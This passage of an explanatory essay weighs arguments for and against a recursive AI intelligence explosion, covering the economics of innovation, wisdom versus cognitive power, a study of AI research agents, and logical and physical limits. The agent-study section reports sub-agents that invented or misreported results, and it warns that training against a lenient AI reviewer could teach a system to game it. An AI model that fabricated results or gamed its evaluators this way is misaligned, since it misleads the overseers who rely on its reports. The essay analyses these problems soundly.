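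The last major claim is that self-improving systems are everywhere and none of them explodes. Better manufacturing robots help make better robots, and empires use their power to expand, but bottlenecks and counter-reactions always appear. Chollet says that no complex real-world system follows the equation $X(t+1) = aX(t)$ with $a$ greater than 1, and that science makes only linear progress even though effort keeps rising. Yudkowsky agrees that recent science looks roughly linear, which he blames on human bureaucracies, but he thinks world GDP clearly refutes the general claim. He is right, because the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for a long time. Yet growth of a few per cent a year is not an explosion, and part of it came from a growing population. GDP growth therefore disproves Chollet's universal rule, but it doesn't show that an AI would grow any faster than the economy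 around it.

### Many small innovations

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion to Chollet's without denying exponential growth. He argues that economies grow mostly through many small innovations that arise in different places and spread as people copy, buy and adapt them. A single project, however clever, produces only a tiny share of the innovations it uses. He imagines a company that asks investors for millions to develop a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. A sensible investor would be wary, because bursts of mutual improvement are common and usually end quickly. Hanson counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

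This is a good reason to bet against any particular company that says it has found such a set of tools. It is a weaker reason to bet against AI as a whole, because Hanson does count three past cases, and we can't tell from his count what the next one would look like. Yudkowsky expects AI to be an exception because earlier inventions did not change their inventors' brains.

In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, the writer Magnus Vinding rejects the distinction between brains and tools on which that reply depends, describing the world as "tools all the way down". To him, a brain is a collection of tools that evolution built out of other tools, and it needs hands, language and culture before it can achieve much. He compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a single informative number that depends on countless things. Nobody expects GDP to explode when it reaches a certain level,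 so he sees little sense in expecting this of intelligence. The comparison counts against the idea of a single critical score, but one tool can still hold back all the rest, and replacing it would then make a large difference.

Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even if human programmers were the main bottleneck today, a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. Progress would then depend on the whole economy again, so asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design its chips, and faster chips let it run more sophisticated simulations and automate more of the design work. This feedback loop has run for decades, yet the company's growth slowed as it got larger.

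Intel isn't a close match for Good's machine, because its chips did only part of the design work and people did the rest. The loop might behave differently if machines did all of it. Vinding accepts that the world economy's growth rate has jumped before, though he thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will again. Whether it will is also an open question, and his argument depends on it.

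The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made this case in *The New Yorker* in 2021 by drawing a comparison with compilers that compile themselves. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a machine can run, and a good one produces faster programs. Since a compiler is also a program, it can translate its own code. Suppose an old, poor compiler has produced a slow version of a new, good one. The slow version can translate its own code to produce a fast version of itself. If the fast version does the same, it produces an identical copy. This recursive process yields only one improvement, and someone has to think of a new optimisation before there can be another.

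The comparison doesn't rule out a program that could think of the new optimisation, which is part of what Good supposed his machine could do. Chiang's wider point is that self-improvement does happen, but in human civilisation as a whole. *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries's reply to Chiang, mostly agrees with that point but disputes his conclusion about computers.

### Whether AI systems could form the community

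Even if these critics are right that only communities keep improving, the community doesn't have to be human. The Foresight essay imagines a single robot containing 100,000 linked human-level minds, each running a hundred times faster than a person, which together would do ten million years' worth of individual thinking every year. *Superintelligence 5*, part of the same reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes a "collective superintelligence" made of smaller intellects, which one can improve by adding more of them or organising them better. Salamon (2011) argues that if human effort is enough to produce AI, a large population of sped-up AIs might produce a rapid cascade of further improvements. So one can accept that only communities keep improving and still expect an intelligence explosion.

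Hall thought that building this community would take a while. In 2007 he estimated that only the ten or so most powerful supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and he expected the first such AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". In his view, self-improvement could not go on without limit until there were many AIs at the level of research scientists. His forecast about programmers was wrong, since writing code was among the first skilled jobs that language models learned to do. The shortage of computers might also be short-lived, since Hall himself expected the same money to buy a thousand times as much computing power after ten years, enough to run a thousand AIs in place of one.

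His argument about bias suggests that a thousand copies of one AI would share its blind spots, so they might work much faster than a single copy and still get stuck on the same problems. The community would need members that approach problems differently, perhaps because of how developers trained them, and it would need some way to tell which of them was right. But machines could share knowledge directly, which would avoid the slow communication that Yudkowsky blames for the defeat of Kasparov's opponents.

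A community of AIs would also need chips, electricity and laboratories, which people currently provide. This dependence could slow it down a great deal, particularly at first. But human scientists also depend on others for their electricity. Unless machines could never buy these things or run the industries that make them, depending on the wider economy doesn't prevent AIs from being the community that improves.

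The Foresight essay does claim that such a community would never understand anything that people couldn't, given enough centuries. It argues that people can carry out by hand any computation a machine can, so some arrangement of people could simulate any AI. That may be true in principle, but people can follow the steps of a computation without understanding what it is about. A thousand clerks could work through the arithmetic of a chess program and beat a grandmaster without any of them knowing the rules of chess.

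The essay also predicts that AI will leave the curve of human progress as it is: "you just change the dates on the x-axis." This prediction matters more for the question of limits. It implies that AIs would run out of things to discover if human science eventually would, only sooner, and that otherwise their progress would go on forever. Endless progress could even fit into a finite time if the AIs kept doubling their speed, like the machines in Chalmers's four-year example. The view that communities do the improving doesn't rule this out, though physics stands in the way.

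The other critics don't argue that improvement has to end either. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. Hanson and Vinding discuss how widely growth spreads and how fast it happens. Chollet comes closest to arguing for a ceiling, saying that the surrounding economy and culture put a hard limit on how useful software can be. But he also says that civilisation keeps improving and that AI will contribute to this, so the limit rises too. He expects roughly linear progress to continue, which, as in Benthall's linear case, rules out an explosion but not endless improvement.

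## The case that cognitive power is not wisdom

Advocates and critics disagree about how far and how fast problem-solving ability can grow. A different objection is that a better problem-solver may have no better judgement about which problems to solve. Chalmers's argument requires the self-amplifying capacity to correlate with the things we care about, and if this objection is right, wisdom might not correlate with it. Poor judgement could also hold back the improvement loop, because each round requires deciding which changes are worth trying.

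### Hofstadter's "intellect" and Bostrom's

In *Anti-Intellectualism in American Life* (1963), Richard Hofstadter asked why a country that had always praised intelligence so often distrusted intellectuals. He distinguished intelligence, which people use to reach limited and clearly stated goals while dropping questions that don't help, from intellect, which they use to question the goals and limits themselves. In a passage quoted in History Unfolding's *The Return of Anti-Intellectualism in American Life* (2018), Hofstadter writes that intelligence seizes the immediate meaning of a situation and evaluates it, whereas intellect "evaluates evaluations".

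Suppose a laboratory wants to raise its model's score on a programming test from 70% to 80%. Finding a way to do it takes intelligence. It takes intellect to ask whether the test still measures good programming, or whether the laboratory should be working on something else.

Intellect in this sense differs from intelligence in more than degree. The journalist Nicholas Lemann, in CJR's *The Tea Party is timeless* (2014), describes it as a habit of mind that rules out the complete self-assurance often associated with very smart people. He also explains that Hofstadter contrasted intellectuals with experts, who put specialised knowledge at the service of people in power. An AI that does whatever research its developers ask for is closer to Hofstadter's expert, however capable it becomes.

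Intellect isn't the same as practical wisdom. Hofstadter called it "extra-practical" (quoted in the American Philosophical Society's *Richard Hofstadter's (APS 1957) Words of Wisdom*). According to Weltzien's (2008) review of his book *Anti-Intellectualism in American Life*, he thought the intellectual habit combined playfulness with piety. Extracts in Goodreads' *Anti-Intellectualism in American Life Quotes* suggest that either can go too far. A playful intellectual grows dissatisfied with whatever seems too certain and turns answers back into questions, while someone too committed may cling to one "constricting idea". Practical wisdom includes knowing when to stop questioning, because a research group that reopened every question would never finish anything, though one that reopened none might spend years on a mistake.

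Bostrom, by contrast, uses "intellect" for any mind. *Superintelligence*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, gives his 1997 definition, under which a superintelligence must far outdo even the most gifted people at almost everything, including "general wisdom". This definition rules out an unwise superintelligence, so the objection becomes a doubt about whether self-improvement leads to superintelligence at all. A machine that surpassed everyone at mathematics and engineering but had poor judgement wouldn't qualify, and the definition gives no reason to expect that further improvement would give it better judgement.

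### What psychologists have measured

Hofstadter offered no measurements, but the psychologist Keith Stanovich makes a similar distinction that researchers can test. He divides deliberate thinking between an "algorithmic mind" and a "reflective mind". The algorithmic mind carries out reasoning, such as keeping several facts in memory or following a long chain of steps, and intelligence tests mostly measure how efficiently it does this. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, beliefs and habits of thought. It determines whether she stops to work something out, how much evidence she looks for, and whether she changes her mind. Intelligence tests reveal little about the reflective mind because the examiner has already chosen the problems and told everyone to try hard.

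In 2008, Stanovich and Richard West examined how cognitive ability relates to a long list of reasoning biases in university students. Many of the biases had almost no correlation with ability. These included the sunk-cost effect, in which people keep paying for a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, and myside bias, in which they weigh evidence in a way that favours what they already think. Other biases did correlate with ability. For example, more able students were less likely to judge an argument valid just because they believed its conclusion.

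University students vary less in ability than the general population, which tends to lower any correlation, but this can't be the whole explanation because some biases correlated with ability among students and others didn't. Stanovich and West thought that ability helps once a person notices that her first answer needs checking, but does much less to make her notice. This is close to the difference between cognitive power and the judgement needed to recognise a problem. The sunk-cost effect and myside bias are also the sort of error that would keep a researcher working on a dead end.

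Other psychologists study wisdom directly. Sternberg, who surveyed experts on the definition of intelligence, thinks wise people use their knowledge for the common good, balancing their own interests against those of other people and society, and the short term against the long. Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin treated wisdom as expertise in life's important and difficult matters. Igor Grossmann studies wise reasoning, which includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, looking for other viewpoints and allowing for change.

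Baltes and Grossmann both measured wisdom by asking people to think through a difficult situation and having raters score their answers. In one of Baltes's problems, a fifteen-year-old girl wants to get married right away. A flat "no" scores badly. A respondent might score better by also considering whether she is terminally ill or lives in a culture where people normally marry at that age. Baltes's raters used five criteria, including knowledge of human nature and the ability to manage uncertainty.

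Scores on such tasks relate only loosely to IQ. Baltes's group found that intelligence tests did little to improve predictions of wisdom scores that already accounted for life experience and styles of thinking. In a 2010 study by Grossmann and his colleagues, older Americans reasoned more wisely about social conflicts than younger ones, despite doing worse on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems quickly.

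Raters in these studies score what people say, and someone can praise humility without having any. The problems are also about family and society, so a high score may not predict good judgement about research. A more basic limitation is that all the participants were human. Chimpanzees have less cognitive power than people and presumably less wisdom too, so the two may well rise together across differences larger than those between people. The human evidence does show that greater cognitive power doesn't always come with greater wisdom, but it doesn't establish whether the same would be true of a machine far more capable than any person. Chalmers himself warned against applying human correlations to artificial systems.

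### Why metacognition might lag behind

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including Grossmann and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, apply this psychology to AI in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024). They argue that people need wisdom because many problems are intractable, meaning that analysis alone can't solve them. Sometimes nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation changes faster than anyone can learn about it. Sometimes finding the best answer would take too much computation, or people must choose between values that can't be compared on a common scale.

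Choosing a research direction is intractable in several of these ways. A laboratory considering spending a year on a new kind of model can't list everything it might discover. Competitors' results may change the project's value before it is finished, and the laboratory can't try every alternative. It still has to choose, and the choice affects the value of all the engineering that follows.

Johnson and colleagues think people handle such problems with strategies at two levels. Object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, stories about cause and effect, and formal analysis, deal with the problem itself. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones. They help a person get the information a strategy needs, choose between strategies that conflict, and notice when a strategy gives an absurd result. They give the example of a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior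 colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust whoever knows most" are both good rules, and the cardiologist is wise because she can tell which one applies.

In their view, AI has improved much more at the object level than at metacognition. They accept that language models can do some metacognitive tasks, such as sorting mathematical problems by the method that would solve them. But models often make up answers when they should admit ignorance, and misjudge both their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. The usual method of training could explain this, because developers reward a model for its outputs, whatever reasoning produced them, so an answer may please a human judge "for the wrong reasons". The authors also suspect that the design of language models contributes, since they produce one piece of a word at a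 time and do little explicit planning.

They propose several remedies. Developers could train a model first to recognise when a situation calls for, say, humility, and then to act accordingly. Developers could also add checkpoints at which the system reviews its own reasoning, or have several AI systems criticise one another.

The paper dates from 2024 and was revised in May 2025, so its account of what models can't do needs checking against later systems. By 2026, researchers could give an agent (a model that works through a long task using software tools) a research log, a separate critic and assistants to check its work. The paper recommended much of this, so testing such agents can show whether the checks lead to better decisions.

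### Two research questions and six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a test of this kind, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, one of the original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

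One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables have shifted away from the data a model was built to handle. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments, and access to the open web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The researchers had to patch a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite, but they didn't help with the research. Nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

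The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and fairly similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those hypotheses. The agent with the personas question had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It tried the first method, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly using small or artificial datasets. It then spent the remaining days arguing that the kind of detector it had failed to build was impossible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper and had worked on the same question, called the inference "a huge leap".

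The agents had plenty of warning. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found. For example, both the AI reviewer and the expert complained that one agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. David Africa, Nguyen's counterpart on the personas paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

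This refines the claim that metacognition lags. The agents were fairly good at monitoring their work, and the main agent caught all five cases in which its assistants had invented or misreported results. But the agents were bad at using what they learned to change the plan, and they gave the most important criticisms about as much weight as the minor ones. Johnson and colleagues count both noticing a problem and changing strategy as metacognition, but an AI system can evidently improve at one without improving much at the other.

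Two further results suggest that more cognitive power doesn't quickly fix this. The researchers first ran both questions with Opus 4.8's extended reasoning turned off. Turning it on made the writing and literature reviews much better, but the same kinds of failure remained. They also asked a different model, Claude Fable 5, to study the failed trials and improve the software that the agents worked in. This small attempt at recursive self-improvement ran into the same problem. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the underlying faults.

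Kirgis and colleagues then gave the same question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, running in OpenAI's own agent software. It chose more realistic data, which was an advance, but its paper again lacked a new contribution. It spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, whereas both Opus agents spent less than half of their money.

Other work they cite supports the same conclusion. Researchers at Epoch, an institute that studies AI progress, gave several leading models a notepad to record what they learned from playing a complex board game, and none had improved after 30 attempts. Kirgis and his co-authors had found in earlier tests that models succeeded at tasks more often than before but were still poor at judging whether they had succeeded.

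This evidence comes from very few runs. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had to submit something and couldn't just report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative paper about tables. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the agents' own AI reviewer also judged the papers inadequate.

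The co-authors disagree about whether to call the agents' weakness poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into one idea. Part of it looks ordinary, such as trouble keeping track of time, and better training might fix that soon. The researchers plan to test newer models on more papers.

### Whether wisdom is anything separate

Under Legg and Hutter's broad definition of intelligence, an agent that wastes six days on a dead end is less intelligent because it achieves fewer goals, so we don't need a separate concept of wisdom to describe what it lacks. Good's ultraintelligent machine would presumably also surpass people at choosing which directions to pursue.

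This reply seems right for a large part of practical wisdom. Choosing a good research direction is a means to an end, and a system that is better at reaching its ends must be better at choosing directions, or at least compensate for choosing badly. But under the broad definition, progress in programming and mathematics shows only that some components of intelligence have improved. Kirgis's agents, for example, could do the engineering and still fail to achieve the goal.

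The definition also takes the agent's final goals as given, so it leaves out judgement about which of them deserve effort. Johnson and colleagues recall Bostrom's parable of a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because someone gave it the goal of making them. Such a machine would be extremely good at achieving its goal but would never consider whether the goal was worth achieving. In Hofstadter's terms, it would have intelligence but no intellect. This is a serious worry about what a superintelligence might do, but it isn't much of an obstacle to recursive self-improvement. A machine that wanted more paperclips could still be excellent at designing its successor, and only poor judgement about means would slow it down.

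Another possibility is that wisdom is just intuition that nobody can explain. Wise people often can't say how they reached a judgement, and Johnson and colleagues discuss the possibility that people who report their reasons are making up a plausible story afterwards. If so, tests that score people's explanations may partly measure how well they tell the story. Even if wisdom is intuition, machines might still acquire it. AlphaGo Zero learned to choose excellent moves without anyone explaining why they were good, though it could learn from the clear result of every game. To learn wisdom the same way, a machine would need enough experience with clear results, and it is uncertain where that would come from.

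People also might not recognise an AI's wisdom if they saw it. Johnson and colleagues ask how humans would know if it exceeded their own. Wegener's contemporaries had the relevant expertise and still rejected continental drift, so a panel of experts might mark down a machine that had chosen a better direction than theirs. This is no defence of Kirgis's agents, whose arguments had faults that anyone could check. The problem would matter more with stronger systems, because a surprising recommendation might be brilliant or foolish, and people might have to wait years to find out which.

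### Whether an improvement loop would train judgement

An improvement loop keeps the changes that seem to work, so it improves judgement only if better judgement raises the score the loop measures. Kirgis and colleagues list several automated research systems that are good at raising a fixed score, such as the speed at which a small model trains. A system can measure a change's effect on such a score within minutes or hours, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good.

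Training on final results would probably improve some judgement as a by-product. If developers reward agents for how a task lasting several days turns out, those that abandon bad approaches early will tend to earn more reward, even if nobody scores that decision. Johnson and colleagues accept that training on outputs may indirectly select for sound strategies. Budgeting and backtracking look learnable this way, since many long tasks with a clear final score require them.

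Judgement is harder to train when its results appear late. Suppose a loop produces a new system every month, but it takes two years to tell whether a research direction was worthwhile. The loop will have gone through 24 generations before its first choice can be assessed. Running many projects side by side would produce more results, but no sooner. A thousand projects with the budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed would cost up to $3 million in model use, which a large laboratory could afford. But if an expert needed two days to grade each paper, grading them all would take one person about eight years. The grades would also reflect only whether experts liked the papers at the time. Such grades are noisy even for human work. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, about half the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

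AI reviewers would be much cheaper. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable one could drive rapid progress, because developers could reward agents for papers that pass. Their results can't show whether such a reviewer exists, because both agents wrote bad papers and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents relied too heavily on its reviews. Training against a lenient reviewer could teach a system to write papers that the reviewer accepts, whether or not they are good, which is an example of a wider problem with weak evaluators.

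A laboratory could also train a model only on texts written before, say, 2015, ask it to choose among the research directions open at the time, and score the choices by what happened afterwards. The laboratory would not have to wait for the results. But the record contains little about directions that nobody pursued, so a choice that looks wrong might have turned out well if someone had tried it. A model trained this way might also learn what worked in one decade of AI research and apply it to a field that had since changed.

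How far this limits recursive self-improvement depends on how much of AI research needs such judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most frontier development is raising well-defined scores, agents with poor judgement could speed it up a great deal while people continued to choose the directions. Those people would then have to make good choices faster as the engineering sped up, with less time to see how their earlier choices had turned out.

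## Whether intelligence has a ceiling

An improvement loop slowed by poor judgement may still reach any level of intelligence eventually, but a ceiling would stop it permanently. Whether intelligence has a ceiling depends partly on how we measure it, because the scores of the same series of machines can approach a fixed number on one scale and grow without limit on another.

### A measure that cannot exceed 1

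Legg and Hutter turned their goal-based definition of intelligence into a formula. They imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment replies with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what it has to do to get it. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

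$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit.

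There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits its data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

The total can't exceed 1. $E$ includes only environments in which $V$ is at most 1. The weights also add up to at most 1 if the programs are "prefix-free", meaning that no program is the beginning of another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) includes this condition in its version of the formula. Suppose the only valid programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which are also the chances that a series of coin flips would begin with each one. Since no series can begin with two of the programs,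 the chances can't add up to more than 1, however many programs there are.

Even the best possible agent scores less than 1, because luck limits the reward it can collect. If the two coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, and a more intelligent agent can't do better. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains that the agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter that makes the best choice at every step. No computer can run AIXI exactly. So on this measure intelligence has a ceiling, and a series of machines could keep getting closer to it without ever reaching it.

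But we can learn very little from this ceiling about how far machines could surpass people. The number 1 comes from how Legg and Hutter limited the rewards and weights, not from a discovery about minds. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe adds at most $2^{-100}$ to the score, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and anything like the real world would take far more than 100 bits. An agent that could run a space programme and one that could barely run a farm might therefore gain almost the same amount from such an environment. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, a choice that *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls "highly nontrivial".

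### Scales that have no top

Elo ratings have no upper limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A chess program that gains 100 points every year is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength, and it is unclear which description is better.

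Chalmers's proportionality thesis can hold on a given scale and fail on the logarithm of that scale. Switching between the two can't create or remove a ceiling, though, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. A change of scale can do that only if it maps an infinite range on one scale to a finite range on the other.

The mean time between failures can become infinite even if a system's intelligence does not. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right goes 100 tasks between failures on average. At 99.9% it goes 1,000 tasks, and at 100% it never fails, so the average becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to the edge of a black hole, where equations once gave an infinite value only because of the coordinates physicists had chosen. A system with an infinite time between failures makes no mistakes on one set of tasks, but it might still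 fail at harder ones. The same could happen with METR's time horizon, a popular measure based on the length of the tasks an AI system can complete.

An ability can have a limit even if the scale that measures it doesn't. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) points out that checkers players have ratings, but researchers have solved checkers, so a program that uses the solution can't improve at the game.

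It is therefore more useful to ask how far the best possible performance on a particular task exceeds what people can do. In noughts and crosses the gap is zero, because a careful child already plays perfectly. In chess it is large enough for programs to beat every human. Any single score for intelligence has to combine thousands of such gaps, using weights that someone has to choose.

### Faster or better

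Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. His formula with Legg counts turns, not how long each turn takes, so a machine that chooses the same actions as another a million times faster gets the same score. Chalmers's machines become both faster and more intelligent, but only the gain in intelligence would raise their scores.

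The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes the point more bluntly. In an objection listed in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he argues that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however much we speed up its thinking. This is true, but only because the dog has no method for choosing chess moves. A chess program has one, so a faster processor lets it look further ahead in a minute and choose a better move. Extra speed improves the quality of a mind's results if its method would have succeeded at the slower speed, given enough time.

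People have such methods for many problems, presumably including the design of better AI, so speed alone could greatly increase what a human-level AI could achieve.

### What a machine can prove about its successor

Some proposed ceilings come from logic. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, its initial code, any available knowledge of the environment, and its utility, such as the total reward expected over the rest of its lifetime. The proof searcher looks for code and a proof that running it now would lead to higher utility than leaving the machine as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the code, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

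If the machine is left as it is, it keeps searching and may find a better change later. A proof that a change is worth making now must therefore show that waiting wouldn't be better. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck at a local maximum, which was one of the worries Chalmers considered.

However, Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computing power, his machine would have to ignore some helpful changes because it couldn't prove that they would help. A real machine would also miss changes whose proofs took too long to find. He isn't troubled by this, because if nobody can prove that a change is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". This reply seems wrong, because engineers rarely prove that a new version of a program is better.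 They test it, and AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without proving anything about its later versions. The limit applies to machines that must prove a change is useful before making it.

A machine that requires proof also has trouble trusting its successor. Suppose a machine acts only when it has proved, in a formal system $S$, that the action is safe, and it is considering building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's proofs in advance, since a cleverer machine should find proofs that the first one couldn't. To trust the successor, the first machine needs the general principle that whatever $S$ proves is true.

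Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, prevents $S$ from proving this. It applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic:

$$\text{if } S \text{ proves "if } S \text{ proves } P\text{, then } P\text{"}, \text{ then } S \text{ proves } P.$$

If $S$ could prove the principle for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. The machine could instead build a successor that reasons in a weaker system, whose reliability $S$ can prove. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor. If the machine starts with only ten successively weaker systems below its own, the proofs can cover only ten generations of successors.

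Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that no system can fully certify a redesigned successor, but that this limits recursive self-improvement without making it impossible. That conclusion is right, because Löb's theorem limits how certain a machine can be about its successor, not how capable the successor can be. Mathematicians also rely on arithmetic even though they can't prove its soundness from within it.

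Doing without proof is risky, though. Yampolskiy worries that errors too small for anyone to notice could accumulate over generations until the system stops working properly. If each of the 73 generations in Chalmers's thousandfold improvement carried a 1% risk of an undetected harmful change, the chance of avoiding any such change would be about 48%.

### What no program can compute

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what a program does. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* treats this as an obstacle to searching blindly through possible programs, because no general test can tell which are very intelligent. He allows that a system may avoid the problem by considering only programs designed for a purpose. Another solution is to judge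 each program only by what it does within a fixed time, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* does. Such a test always finishes, although a program might pass it and fail later.

Yampolskiy also argues that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, but his argument confuses two meanings of "can solve": being able to solve a problem now and being able to solve it eventually. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. He argues that the rewriting was part of how the program found the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. But someone who can't speak Japanese today may be able to learn it in five years, and she still gains an ability by learning it. An improvement that turns five years of work into five minutes is a large one, even if the original program would eventually have solved the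 problem.

Matthew Mahoney's bound on Kolmogorov complexity, which Yudkowsky thought irrelevant to any real explosion, comes from considering a series of programs in which each one writes the next without any outside input. To recreate the millionth program, one needs only the first program and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write down. The millionth program can therefore be only about 20 bits more complex than the first. In general, the increase after $n$ generations is at most about $\log_2 n$ bits.

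The bound is correct, but it measures information, not skill. In principle, anyone could recreate the trained AlphaGo Zero from the rules of Go, the training code and a short formula for its random numbers. Its complexity therefore hardly increased as it went from making random moves to playing better than any human. A system that improves itself in isolation can't learn new facts about the outside world, such as the mass of a newly discovered particle, but it can use the facts it already has to become much more capable.

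In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) cite a proof that internal revision keeps a system within its current "computational layer". They take this to mean that, under the proof's assumptions, internal revision cannot produce the qualitative jump in capability that accounts of runaway self-improvement often assume.

Lu (2026) gives the proof in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, which Chen and colleagues cite under an earlier title. The proof concerns tasks that require a yes or no for every whole number, such as deciding whether the number is prime. A layer is the set of all such tasks that some program could decide with the help of a fixed outside resource, such as a database. Lu considers an agent that can rewrite anything about itself, including the part that does the improving. If a program with the same resource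 could carry out every rewrite, the agent never leaves its layer, because one program could simulate the whole history of rewrites. In particular, the agent can never decide, for every program that uses the resource, whether that program halts.

The theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic, always finishes and never gives a wrong answer, and that the outside resource stays the same. It also ignores time and memory. Without an outside resource, a 1980s home computer with unlimited storage is in the same layer as the fastest supercomputer. Human beings are too, unless our brains do something that no computer can. Lu says the result sets no quantitative limit on practical improvement, and gives the example of an agent that keeps storing answers, so the range of questions it can quickly answer grows forever. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that a machine could greatly surpass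 people.

### How far away the physical limits are

Yampolskiy has no doubt that physics limits computation, and he concludes that the amount of matter in the universe limits intelligence. He doesn't give the numbers himself, but three well-known results provide them.

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, $kT \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase roughly $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second at Landauer's limit. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but many are around $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second. If each operation erased 10,000 bits, a perfectly efficient computer could do about 700 times as much computing as a brain on the same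 power. With the output of a one-gigawatt power station, it could match about 35 billion brains. A computer that avoided erasing information could in principle use even less energy, so this isn't an absolute limit.

Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s how quickly matter could process information if quantum mechanics were the only constraint. The limit is the square of the speed of light divided by Planck's constant, or about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits per second for each kilogram. In 2000, Seth Lloyd calculated a maximum of $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer, which is more than $10^{35}$ times the estimate for the brain. Nobody expects to build Lloyd's computer, which would have to turn all its mass into energy and run at hundreds of millions of degrees. But even a computer a billion billion times slower would perform more than $10^{17}$ times as many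 operations per second as the brain.

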